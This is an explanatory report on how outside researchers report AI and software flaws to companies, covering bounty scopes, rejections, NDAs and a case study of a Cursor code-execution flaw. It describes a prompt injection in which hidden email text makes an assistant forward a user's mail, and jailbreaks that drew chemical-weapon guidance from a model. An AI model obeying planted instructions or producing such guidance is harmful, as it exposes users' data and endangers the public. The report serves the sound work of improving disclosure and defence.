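# What outside researchers can do when an AI company rejects their safety report

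## How a safety report is made and how it gets rejected

An outside researcher is anyone who tests an AI system without being employed or contracted by its developer. Some are academics or security professionals; others are hobbyists, or users who noticed something odd. They look for flaws, which are reproducible faults in a system's security or behavior that could cause harm. Someone who finds a flaw usually has to tell the company, because in most cases only the company can change the product. The company then judges its own product, mostly in private, deciding whether the report is valid, how serious the flaw is and whether to do anything.

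The procedure comes from software security. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between researchers and software makers, describes six phases in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. A researcher discovers a problem and reports it, an analyst checks and ranks the report, the company develops a remedy, the public learns of the problem, and the remedy reaches the systems in use. AI companies adopted much of this procedure. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that Anthropic and OpenAI took reports through HackerOne and Bugcrowd, two platforms that also serve ordinary software companies.

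### One report from start to finish

In a made-up case, Dana, a graduate student, is testing an AI assistant that reads and answers its users' email. On March 2 she sends her own test account a message that tells the assistant, in white text on a white background, to forward the account's ten latest emails to another address. The assistant forwards them. This is a prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text where a model will read it and the model treats the text as a command. It is also a security vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker reach data, accounts or computers they should not reach.

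Dana now needs somewhere to send the report. Some companies have a vulnerability disclosure program, which is a published channel and set of rules for reporting flaws, without payment. A bug bounty is a similar program that pays for the reports it accepts. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found no reporting channel at 36% of 264 vendors. Many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know about the channels that do exist.

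The company runs a bug bounty, and Dana reads the rules before writing anything. Her finding is within the scope, the list of flaws the company accepts reports about. The company also offers a safe harbor, a promise not to sue, report or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow the rules. Some programs also require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract not to reveal specified information, but this one does not.

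Her report gives the hidden text, the steps to repeat the attack and the number of times it worked. She adds the model version and says that she used the website, though the form has no box for either. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need such details because the same model may be available through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. Reporting forms have between 7 and 53 fields, but most ask for nothing about the model beyond its name.

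The next stage is triage, when the company first sorts reports by validity and severity. Dana gets an automatic receipt within a minute. In July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and four partner agencies published advice on how companies should handle this stage. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) suggests that companies make contact within a set time, such as two to three business days. Dana waits ten business days. On March 12, an analyst writes that the attack works and that the company rates it as serious. The report's status changes to "triaged", which HackerOne's *Report States* uses to mean that the platform or the company has confirmed the flaw and that the flaw still exists.

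The company asks for an embargo, a period in which the flaw is kept private, and the two sides agree to end it on May 31. In this approach, called coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the company first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. Under full disclosure, Dana would publish the details whether or not the company had fixed the flaw. CISA favors coordination but warns that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, since attackers may find the same flaw on their own. If the attack also worked on other companies' assistants, Dana could give the report to a coordinator, a third party that passes it to every affected company and manages publication.

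On April 20 the company changes the assistant so that it asks the user before forwarding anything. Dana tries her message again and it fails, so the change counts as a fix, meaning that the reported flaw no longer works after it. She publishes her account, and the company posts a notice crediting her.

### Harmful advice, bias and other behavioral flaws

Suppose Dana had instead found that the assistant, without being hacked, occasionally recommends a dangerous dose when users ask about their medicines. CVE, the main public catalog of software vulnerabilities, defines a vulnerability by its harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component, and bad medical advice harms none of these. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) pointed out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that many serious reports of bias fall outside the definition for the same reason.

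Some reported flaws may also have no patch. One team could write and test a fix for the forwarding attack, but Cattell and colleagues write that correcting a model's behavior may mean retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. OpenAI left model safety issues out of its first bug bounty because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed," according to program rules quoted by TechTarget in 2023. In March, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate Safety Bug Bounty for certain kinds of abuse and safety risk, but for flaws outside its listed categories it still looks for "actionable, discrete remediation steps."

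Google takes a similar position on harmful content, saying that fixing such issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) quote this view in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* and dispute it, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of attacks after seeing a few examples. Their objection is about jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block, and it seems right for those. It is less convincing for the wrong dose, where a dangerous answer can look almost exactly like a correct one.

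Researchers also have to prove the flaw. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so one screenshot shows only that something happened once. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects it to miss some messages, so even thousands of misses may not be a flaw, but a simple way to get past it is. OpenAI requires a prompt injection to work at least half the time. That threshold is sensible for an attack, but a similar one for medical advice would exclude an error that appears in one conversation in a hundred, or ten thousand in every million. Researchers therefore need a count of trials, and Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, ask for such figures in every report about a model's outputs. But the company has far more data, so it can reply that the system is performing within normal limits, and nobody outside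 can check.

Some evidence may be illegal to possess, such as sexual images of children produced by an image generator. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems tell researchers what to do in such cases.

Severity is also harder to settle than in software security, where a common scoring system gives both sides something to argue from. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that in September 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute still listed how to judge the severity of attacks on AI safeguards as an open question, especially when nobody knows where the model will be used. Reports of bias add a complication because they may themselves rest on a biased sample.

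Jailbreaks fall between the two categories. Like security vulnerabilities, they involve an attacker and a defense, but they produce text or images rather than expose someone else's data. Many security programs reject reports of them.

### The forms a rejection takes

The simplest form of rejection is silence. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety program MATS, emailed xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, about a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request. The email included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He used the address that xAI's bounty rules give for model issues. In his essay with Gleave, he says he received only an automated response. Outside researchers in this position can't tell whether the company never read their report or read it and decided to ignore it.

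A company can also reject a report as out of scope, which means that the reporting channel doesn't cover that kind of flaw, not that the flaw isn't real. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported in October 2025 that Google's AI bounty excludes jailbreaks. Google directs people to the feedback buttons inside its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and got no acknowledgment, no way to track the complaint, and nowhere to describe a method of attack rather than a single bad answer.

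On HackerOne, the label "Informative" means that a report contains valid information but requires no action. Companies also use it for out-of-scope reports, problems they have already disclosed and risks they have decided to accept. A researcher may therefore not know whether the company considers the flaw harmless, or harmful but tolerable. Intigriti, a rival platform, distinguishes "out of scope" from "informative" in its *Submission states & close reasons*.

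In other cases the company agrees that something is wrong but disputes the severity. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several large developers before release. Even with those contacts, he and Barton-Cooper report that companies "listen, but contest severity" and set their own timetable for changes. They argue that developers have a motive to rate findings as less severe, because they advertise how well their models withstand testing and because a written record of a known risk could help someone sue them. This motive is plausible, but it doesn't show that any particular rating was wrong, and the grading criteria that would help settle the matter are often secret.

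A company may instead reply that the system is behaving as intended. Much then depends on whose intentions count. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behavior outside the model's defined intent and scope, so a vague statement of purpose makes it easy for a company to reject a report. Longpre and colleagues also count behavior that allows the violation of an implicit policy, which gives the researcher more grounds to dispute the rejection.

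The last form of rejection looks like success because the company accepts the report and perhaps pays for it, but never fixes the flaw. When a report is marked "Triaged" on HackerOne, the company is expected to act on it according to its priorities, with no common deadline. Users are no better off than if the company had not replied, although the researcher has written confirmation that the flaw exists.

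Many rejections are correct. Triage teams receive reports that are wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce, and a report can look damning without revealing any fault in the system. But a mistaken rejection also hurts the researcher. HackerOne adds 7 points to a researcher's reputation for a resolved report, adds none for an informative one and subtracts 5 for one marked "not applicable", so researchers who care about their score have a reason not to report a borderline behavioral flaw.

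### After the rejection

An employee who blows the whistle typically has internal documents, a duty of confidentiality and, in some places, legal protection against retaliation. An outside researcher who wants to go further has no job at the company to lose, but can usually show only what the product does from the outside, and may get no help from whistleblower laws written for workers.

The routes that remain are these:

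- Appeal inside the company, by asking for a second review or finding someone on the team that could make the change.
- Go to an executive who can overrule the triage team.
- Send the report to an outside coordinator such as CERT/CC.
- Give the evidence to a journalist, who can test it and ask the company for comment.
- Publish on social media or a personal site, in outline or in full.
- Complain to a regulator with authority over the company.

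Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose adding a clearinghouse, a body that would receive, grade and distribute flaw reports for many companies. Another proposal is an ombudsman, an independent office that investigates complaints against an organization and recommends or orders a remedy.

None of the existing routes guarantees a result. Shayne Longpre, a lead author of *FLARE-AI*, said in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) that researchers either email flaws quietly to the developer and never hear of them again or broadcast them on social media, and that neither approach ensures a fix. Finding out which routes do better requires comparing real cases on the same facts, and five are enough for a start. Time is counted from the first report, even if the researcher writes again. A reply is substantive only if someone at the company addresses the report's content, so an automatic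 receipt does not count.

The date of a fix is harder to establish. Most AI products run on the company's servers, where users often cannot see which version they are using, and users can no longer reproduce the old flaw once the company has changed the model. Often the best available date is the day someone retested and found the flaw gone. A fix released the day after a newspaper article may have been in preparation for weeks, so the order of events alone does not show that the article caused it.

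| Fact | Dana's report (invented) | Barton-Cooper's report to xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Date of first report | March 2 | October 2025 |
| Form of rejection | None | Silence |
| Route taken afterwards | None needed | Published account, August 2026 |
| Time to a substantive reply | 10 days | No reply by August 2026 |
| Time to a fix | 49 days | Unknown |

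## What AI companies agree to hear: 264 reporting policies compared

Barton-Cooper sent his jailbreak to xAI's safety address because the company's bug bounty does not take reports about its models. Many AI companies exclude such reports from their bounties, so researchers who submit them lose the payment, and often the promised reply time, that a bounty offers. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a University of Edinburgh study of 264 AI vendors, is the widest survey of these policies. It found that 36% of the vendors have no reporting channel and only 18% mention AI risks in their policies.

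### How the researchers chose and read the policies

Piao and colleagues chose companies from product lists in nine AI-related categories published by Gartner, a market research firm, and merged the entries of companies with several products. They did not rely on vendors' own descriptions because some companies advertise products as AI that barely use it. The 264 companies range from developers of large models, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, to makers of apps that run on somebody else's model. For each company, the researchers searched bounty platforms, the web and security.txt, a standard file in which websites list a security contact. They found nothing for 96 companies and collected 168 documents from the others, though 21 vendors give only an email address or a similar contact. About 40% of the sample runs a bug bounty, and 16% has a disclosure program that doesn't pay.

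The team divided each document into up to 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and response times. They then examined the policies of the 48 vendors that mention AI flaws and found 422 relevant passages. Two researchers independently labeled the same 100 passages, and their agreement was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). One of them labeled the rest. The team also used archived copies to trace 205 changes to the policies between 2018 and 2025.

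Finally, they compared the policies with past harms recorded in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures submitted by journalists, users and researchers. It held 1,130 incidents up to December 2024, 320 of which involved vendors in the sample.

### Which flaws are in scope

The study counted how often vendors explicitly accept or exclude each kind of flaw:

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
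|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data that should be off limits | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages are easy to misread, and the order of the rows is more reliable than any single figure. Three of the eleven vendors that take a position on jailbreaks accept them, which gives 27%, but those three are only about 1% of the whole sample. The counts for hallucinations are even smaller, and the paper's introduction gives 17% where one in seven is 14%.

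The acceptance rate was 91% for flaws that vendors define by a broken security goal, such as an attacker reading another customer's files. Vendors are much less willing to accept flaws defined by what the model writes. A researcher can therefore get different answers for the same discovery, depending on whether the report describes a jailbreak or the data stolen through it.

Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly recorded incidents, but only 5% of vendors accept reports about such problems. The real mismatch may be smaller, because the incident database relies on press coverage and public submissions. It therefore probably contains too many misinformation cases and too few security flaws that companies fixed quietly. Even so, someone who finds one of the more commonly reported kinds of harm will usually find no program that accepts reports about it.

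### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three groups by their stance on AI flaw reports. One group, of 46 vendors, is called proactive because its members tell researchers how to report AI flaws. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively encourage such reports and explain what counts. Another 29, including Apple and Amazon, add AI products or attack types to their ordinary security rules with little explanation. The other eight, including OpenAI at the time, exclude AI flaws from their bounties but accept unpaid reports another way, such as through a web form or a separate email address.

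The largest group is the 115 vendors that have some way to report a security problem but have written nothing about AI. They may still accept reports of AI flaws. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, didn't mention AI flaws in its policy, yet it had patched a prompt injection that let attackers run their own code.

The remaining 103 vendors are restrictive. Nearly all have no channel, and only seven explicitly exclude AI reports. The bank Nubank, one of the seven, described its exclusion as temporary.

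These labels are only a rough guide for a researcher choosing where to report. Google and Meta are both in the most welcoming group, yet both exclude jailbreaks. A flaw in an app may also come from another company's model, and the researcher often can't tell which company that is. Among model developers, 48% address AI flaws in their policies, but a far smaller share of the companies building on those models do.

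The study measured what companies promise to receive. It has no data on how many reports they received or accepted, or how many flaws they fixed, and the team could not see the rules of ten invitation-only programs. A company with a narrow policy and a diligent security team could fix more flaws than one that has a generous policy but doesn't read the reports it receives. Piao and colleagues call for research on how a policy's design affects what gets fixed.

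The policies also change quickly. More than fifteen companies revised their AI rules in the first eight months of 2025. The data end in August 2025, and a later conference poster with the same title (Piao, Li and Woods, 2026) gives the same figures, so finding newer changes means checking the companies' own rules.

### Five large developers in late 2026

OpenAI has changed the most. It now runs separate programs for security, safety and biological weapons. In November, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the company had raised the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical security flaws more than fourfold on average. Before bonuses, a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn $30,000, and an exceptional one $100,000.

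The safety program, which opened in March, pays far less. SecurityWeek reports a maximum of $7,500, for severe, consistently reproducible problems submitted with clear recommendations for mitigating them. OpenAI accepts reports of attackers hijacking its AI agents, leaks of its proprietary information and ways around its account restrictions. Its safety and security teams sort the reports and can pass them to each other. Jailbreaks remain out of scope, and OpenAI's (2025) security policy for assigning catalog numbers to vulnerabilities excludes hallucinations. That policy directs people with model safety issues to "dedicated channels" without naming one.

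Biology is the exception. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary bounty for universal jailbreaks into an ongoing private program and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Researchers must apply and, if accepted, sign an NDA. The test is narrow. In the version that opened in April, described in *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2026), researchers had to find one prompt that got the model to answer five biology questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation.

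Anthropic's public bounty covers its infrastructure and code. In rules dated May 2026, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations and asks researchers to report these by email instead, but its list of voluntary commitments gives a different address for jailbreaks. The company also pays for universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas through a program that researchers apply to join. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) put the top reward at $25,000. At least one round, announced in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, tested safeguards not yet deployed publicly, so it could not help people who had found a flaw in the product they were using. Since 2026 Anthropic has also had an open, unpaid program for jailbreaks related to cyberattacks.

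Google excluded jailbreaks even before it launched its AI bounty in October 2025. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed a Google abuse program that accepted reports of prompt attacks, training data extraction and model theft, but not jailbreaks. Google also has feedback buttons and a form for reporting unlawful content. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the form and found a notice that filling it in does not guarantee any action.

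They also found in August 2026 that Meta and SpaceXAI, the new name of xAI, exclude jailbreaks and other problems with model content from their reporting policies. According to their essay, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report a jailbreak.

| Company | Main focus of its bounties | Where a jailbreak report can go |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security flaws, hijacked agents, some other safety risks | Private biology program, by application |
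| Anthropic | Security flaws | Email, private program by application, or open program for cyber jailbreaks |
| Google | Security flaws and listed attacks on AI systems | Feedback buttons or legal complaint form |
| Meta | Security flaws | No concrete route |
| SpaceXAI | Security flaws | Safety email address |

In every row the company grades the report itself, although Anthropic and its partners have drafted a common severity scale for cyber jailbreaks.

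Barton-Cooper used the route in the last row. After the automated reply, he had no bounty submission to reopen, and publishing the jailbreak would have given it to anyone who wanted a chemical weapon. When he and Gleave described the case ten months later, they left out the method.

One unanswered email doesn't show how xAI treats reports in general, and Barton-Cooper describes it while arguing for a new system. But his experience elsewhere was similar. He and Gleave write that they needed personal contacts on the right teams at AI companies to draw attention to their findings, but most outside researchers don't have such contacts.

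### What the NDAs forbid

A researcher who joins a private jailbreak program gives up the right to talk about it. The NDA for OpenAI's April program covers all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Taken literally, "communications" would include an email from OpenAI rejecting a report. Anthropic's wording, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote it, bars participants from disclosing any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", without express consent. Neither passage sets an end date for these restrictions.

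Some secrecy is justified, because a working method for extracting weapons instructions is dangerous to publish before a fix, and parts of it may stay useful to attackers afterwards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that an NDA should cover harmful outputs and full prompts. They object to the ban on describing the work in general terms once the company has fixed the flaw or had reasonable time to do so. They also think the agreements leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Forbidding that warning seems harder to defend than forbidding general descriptions, since it would leave the second company's users exposed.

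Ordinary security reports come with looser terms. Anthropic says in its public bounty rules that it supports researchers' right to publish and will never try to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other organizations. But it asks them to keep even the existence of a flaw private until it gives written permission to publish, and the rules set no deadline for that permission. OpenAI asks for confidentiality until it has a fix or a sufficient mitigation, then works out a publication date with the researcher.

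OpenAI gives itself more freedom to publish flaws than it gives outside researchers. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) allows it to publish a flaw in another company's software without permission if that company does not respond, seems unlikely to act, has not been diligent or disagrees materially with OpenAI about the flaw's severity. Outside researchers face the same situations after a rejection, but OpenAI's rules for incoming security reports contain no matching permission. The comparison is weaker for the biology program, because publishing a route to weapons instructions carries different risks from publishing a software bug.

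### Why companies keep the scope narrow

Companies give several reasons for excluding AI flaws. In the policies that Piao and colleagues read, eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven said the supposed attack was expected model behavior. Five cited problems that researchers cannot reproduce reliably, four cited low risk, and two cited the lack of a direct fix. Amazon excludes hallucinations because they have "no clear application security impact" for it to verify.

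Google has argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. The first argument works if the result is a rude poem, but instructions for hurting someone else can harm people outside the session. The second argument is probably true, but ordinary software can't be completely secure either, and Google still pays people who find security holes in it.

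A more practical reason is the work of sorting reports. A bounty attracts people who want money, and almost anyone can get a chatbot to produce something objectionable. AI has also made reports easier to write. Anthropic now warns that it may close false or theoretical reports written by AI as "Not Applicable" and requires a working demonstration with every submission. This is a fair argument against paying for every bad answer, but it does not explain why a company would leave a detailed report about chemical weapons unanswered.

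Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain it. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting risks because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". Negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, is easier to prove against a company that knew about the danger. As evidence that liability worries AI companies, the essay cites OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in favor of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI. OpenAI retreated from that position after a public backlash.

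Liability could explain why a company is reluctant to investigate a report or put a severity rating in writing, since doing so could create a second document in which its own staff confirm the flaw and rate it as serious. It is a weaker explanation for failing to reply at all. The researcher's email still exists if the company ignores it, and a dated warning that nobody answered could look worse in court than a reasoned reply.

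This explanation also doesn't easily account for the differences between programs. Data breaches lead to lawsuits too, yet companies pay large sums for written evidence of the flaws that cause them. OpenAI, which testified for the bill, is also one of the two companies that invite reports of jailbreaks for biological weapons, where the potential liability is enormous. Perhaps the fear of liability matters most when a company doubts it can fix the problem, since a record of a problem shows carelessness unless a prompt repair follows. That would fit fairly well with which problems the programs cover. But the evidence so far is a motive and a lobbying position, and the essay offers no internal document or testimony showing that a company left a report unanswered for this reason.

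### Asking for a second review

Researchers whose reports are rejected have few options under these rules. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and to make its best efforts to keep researchers informed, but it decides "at our sole discretion" whether a vulnerability exists. The rules provide for no appeal and no second reviewer. OpenAI also reserves decisions about safety rewards for itself. New people see a report when OpenAI transfers it between its safety and security teams, but transfers are meant to get reports to the right program, and researchers have no stated right to request one.

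Researchers can ask staff at HackerOne and Bugcrowd to step in when a company stops answering or closes a report they believe is valid. The staff can press the company for a reply or a better explanation, but they cannot make it accept the flaw or change the product when the company's rules leave that decision to the company. The platforms also depend on these companies as customers. Mediation is of little use for most jailbreaks and harmful answers, because a researcher who reported the problem through a safety email address or feedback button has no submission on the platform to dispute.

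The best way to appeal within the company is often to submit a stronger report. Several of the most welcoming vendors in the Edinburgh study make exceptions to their exclusions, five of them for demonstrable harm and four for a reliable or convincing demonstration. OpenAI may also make exceptions, case by case, for fixable flaws that lead directly to user harm. A researcher whose jailbreak report was rejected as out of scope could therefore test whether the same method makes an AI agent change a user's account or reveal private data. If it does, the company's own rules may require it to treat the finding as a security vulnerability.

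Proving more harm has limits, though. Anthropic forbids researchers from exploiting a vulnerability further than needed to show it exists, and from threatening to disclose one irresponsibly. A researcher who responds to a rejection with a bigger attack or an angry ultimatum may lose the company's promise not to sue. Proving more harm also doesn't help with the wrong medicine dose, which harms the user without any attacker and will look no more like a security flaw in a second report.

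Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent expert to hear appeals in these cases. They note that users of the forum Hacker News criticized OpenAI's biology bounty partly because participants have no recourse after a rejection. The NDA also bars participants from taking their findings to another company or a journalist, which a researcher who reported by email without signing anything can still do.

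## Cursor, 2025–2026: seven months of private appeals, then publication

Winning an appeal doesn't guarantee a fix. In January 2026 Mindgard, a firm that sells security testing for AI systems, persuaded HackerOne to reopen a rejected report about the AI code editor Cursor. Mindgard then waited six months for an answer from the editor's maker, also called Cursor, before it published full details of the flaw.

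On Windows, Cursor looked for the user's copy of Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, and automatically ran any program named git.exe that it found at the top level of an open project folder. An attacker could put a malicious program with that name in a public project and wait for developers to download and open the project. The program would then run with the developer's permissions, without a click or a warning. The attack needed no jailbreak or prompt injection. Mindgard demonstrated it with a renamed copy of the Windows Calculator, and new calculators kept appearing for as long as the project stayed open.

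### Private appeals, December to June

Most of the dates come from Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*. Mindgard has a commercial interest in the story, and its post promotes AI security testing. The post also gives two counts of the Cursor releases that shipped in the meantime, "197+" and "more than 70", without explaining the difference. But Cursor has since admitted that it didn't give the researchers a timely answer, which was their main complaint.

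Mindgard found the flaw on December 15, 2025, and emailed Cursor's address for security reports the same day. Cursor promises on its security page to acknowledge reports within five business days, according to The Hacker News (2026). Mindgard wrote again on December 18 and still had no reply four weeks later.

On January 13, Mindgard posted publicly on LinkedIn asking for a contact at Cursor. Someone named the company's chief information security officer in the comments, and two days later that officer answered the original email. No other step before publication worked as well for so little effort. A post like this can leave out what the flaw is, so it gives attackers little to work with, and the researcher can still publish later. But the post only solved the problem of finding a contact. The officer explained that an automated invitation to Cursor's private bug bounty on HackerOne had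 failed, and invited Mindgard manually.

Mindgard submitted the report to HackerOne the same day. On January 16, it was closed as "Informative" and out of scope. Mindgard objected, and HackerOne reproduced the attack and reopened the report that day. Mindgard doesn't identify who closed it, but it may have been HackerOne's own staff, since HackerOne didn't confirm until January 20 that the details had reached Cursor.

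The appeal gave Mindgard independent confirmation of the flaw, but a platform can't make a company act. Mindgard asked for updates on February 16, March 3 and April 1 and got none. HackerOne said in March that it had contacted Cursor, and in April that Cursor had provided no update. Mindgard's direct message to Cursor's security chief on March 17 also failed, although the same person had fixed the invitation problem in January. Perhaps Cursor had already decided the report was out of scope and nobody told Mindgard, which would fit the company's later statement.

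On June 1, Mindgard told HackerOne that it intended to publish, and HackerOne sent guidance on disclosure two days later. Mindgard describes full disclosure as a last resort for when "every other path has failed", but its timeline doesn't include a direct warning to Cursor with a publication date, or a report to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. Either step might have produced an answer without exposing the details.

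### Publication and the CVE record

Mindgard went public on July 14, 2026, 211 days after its first report. A Cursor spokesperson told the security news site Dark Reading that "we are addressing this", a more definite answer than seven months of private messages had produced. It's FOSS quoted the reply the next day in *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users*.

Also on July 15, the security firm VulnCheck reserved a number in the public CVE catalog for the flaw. VulnCheck's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026) appeared two days later as CVE-2026-63093. VulnCheck rated the severity 8.7 or 8.8 out of 10, depending on the version of the scoring system.

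A CVE record can put pressure on a company because the company doesn't necessarily control it. Cursor could decide what its bounty covered, but another organization could still list the flaw and rate it as high severity. Within an hour of the rating, CISA had added its own assessment, rating the technical impact "total", and Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, listed the record the same day (*CVE-2026-63093*, 2026).

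In *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a customer wrote that their security team had paused use of the editor after the disclosure. The customer wanted an official notice naming the fixed version, because press articles don't satisfy most security reviews. The pause was a direct business cost for Cursor, but the customer attributed it to the disclosure and its coverage, so it's unclear how much pressure the CVE record added.

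### The dispute over responsibility

In *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026), Cursor said it had reviewed the report and found it out of scope under a "shared responsibility model". Under this model, customers choose which projects, prompts and tools they bring into the editor, and Cursor gives them controls for managing the risk. It said its bounty program generally excludes flaws that depend on malicious material already being in the editor.

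Cursor also argued that the practical risk was small because the attack worked only on Windows and required a file with a specific name in a specific place. Customers who expected to handle malicious projects could turn on Workspace Trust, a setting that opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode. Requiring a specific file name is a weak defense, because the attacker names the file.

Mindgard replied in *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* that customers can share responsibility only for decisions they know they are making. Developers open unfamiliar projects every day to read them, and Cursor gave no sign that opening one could run a program. Mindgard also pointed to other Git tools, including GitPython and Git LFS, whose developers had fixed the same kind of weakness. The accepted remedy is to look for Git only in trusted locations.

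It also objected to Workspace Trust. The setting is off by default, as Oasis Security had already pointed out in an analysis quoted by The Hacker News (2025). Restricted mode disables the AI features that people use Cursor for, and trusting a project brings back the vulnerable behavior. Cursor also had not shown publicly that restricted mode stopped this attack.

These users had only opened a folder, and Cursor ran the program. Cursor's argument would be reasonable if they had chosen to run it, since no editor can make a stranger's program safe. The company had also treated a similar problem differently before. Mascellino (2026), in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust*, describes a flaw that Cursor patched in 2025, in which a file supplied with a project started an attacker's server when the user opened it. That flaw received a CVE number and a severity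 rating of 8.8.

Mindgard had an even stronger argument when it distinguished whether a bounty covers a flaw from whether the flaw puts customers at risk. A company can refuse to pay for a report and still fix the flaw, and Cursor eventually did fix it.

### When the fix arrived

In August, Cursor updated its statement to say that the editor now finds Git through a checked, absolute path and rejects any copy inside the open folder. It advised users to install version 3.13.25 or later. Cursor staff confirmed in the forum thread that the code itself had changed, so the company was no longer relying on Workspace Trust alone.

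The notice is dated August, but the software came out earlier. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor IDE* (2026), an outside log of Cursor's releases, lists 3.13.21 as the newest version on July 27. On July 31, it recorded the stable release moving from 3.13.25 to 3.14.7. Version 3.13.25 therefore reached users between those two dates, 13 to 17 days after publication.

Some press reports date the fix earlier. The forum customer cites coverage in which a spokesperson said that Cursor had addressed the flaw on July 13, the day before publication. Ofonagoro (2026) also wrote in *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability* that the patch came shortly before Mindgard's disclosure. This is hard to reconcile with "we are addressing this", or with Cursor's choice of 3.13.25 as the version to install. The stable release was still 3.11.19 on July 15, according to Tech Dev Notes. An engineer may have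 changed the code on July 13, and the change may have taken two weeks to reach everyone.

Mindgard's evidence doesn't establish when the flaw was fixed, because the last test it describes was on April 30, using version 3.2.16. The forum customer later found that the planted program no longer started, even with Workspace Trust off, but gave neither a date nor a version number for that test. Late July is the best-supported date for a fix that users could rely on, but the exact day is unknown.

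### Did publication cause the fix?

The timing suggests that publication prompted the repair. Seven months of private appeals produced no visible fix, and the version that Cursor recommends came out about two weeks after publication. Cursor's own reasoning is stronger evidence. The company considered the flaw to be the customer's responsibility and so had little reason to schedule a repair, which means something probably changed its priorities. The press coverage, the CVE record and the customer's complaint all resulted from publication.

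If Cursor fixed the flaw on July 13, the day before publication, then publication did not cause the fix. Mindgard's June 1 warning to HackerOne could still explain it, if HackerOne passed the warning on. Other researchers would want to know whether the warning prompted the fix, because a warning that works spares users the period when an attack is public but no fix is available.

Cursor fixed other flaws after private reports. The security firm Novee worked with Cursor on a different flaw involving Git. Hackread's *Cursor AI IDE Vulnerability Allows Code Execution Via Hidden Git Hooks* dates that fix to February 2026, the month when Mindgard's first request for an update went unanswered. In July another firm, Manifold Security, reported that Cursor's command-line tool could run commands from a downloaded project before asking whether the user trusted it. Cursor changed this in three days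 and closed the report as "informative" six days later, partly because the attack required the user to open a malicious project.

| Fact | Mindgard | Novee | Manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of first report | December 15, 2025 | Unknown | July 20, 2026 |
| Form of rejection | Out of scope, then silence | None known | Closed as informative after the fix |
| Route taken afterwards | LinkedIn, HackerOne, security chief, full disclosure | None needed | Published on August 10 |
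| Time to a substantive reply | 32 days, or about 7 months if HackerOne's staff closed the report | Unknown | 9 days |
| Time to a fix | Probably 224 to 228 days | Unknown; fixed in February 2026 | 3 days for the main flaw |

These cases weaken the argument that Cursor acts only under public pressure. Novee's case is the better evidence, because Manifold's report arrived six days after Mindgard's publication, when Cursor had an unusual reason to hurry. Manifold's case does show that Cursor can fix a flaw even when it labels the report "informative". Cursor might therefore have eventually fixed Mindgard's flaw quietly, perhaps as part of other work on how the editor handles Git.

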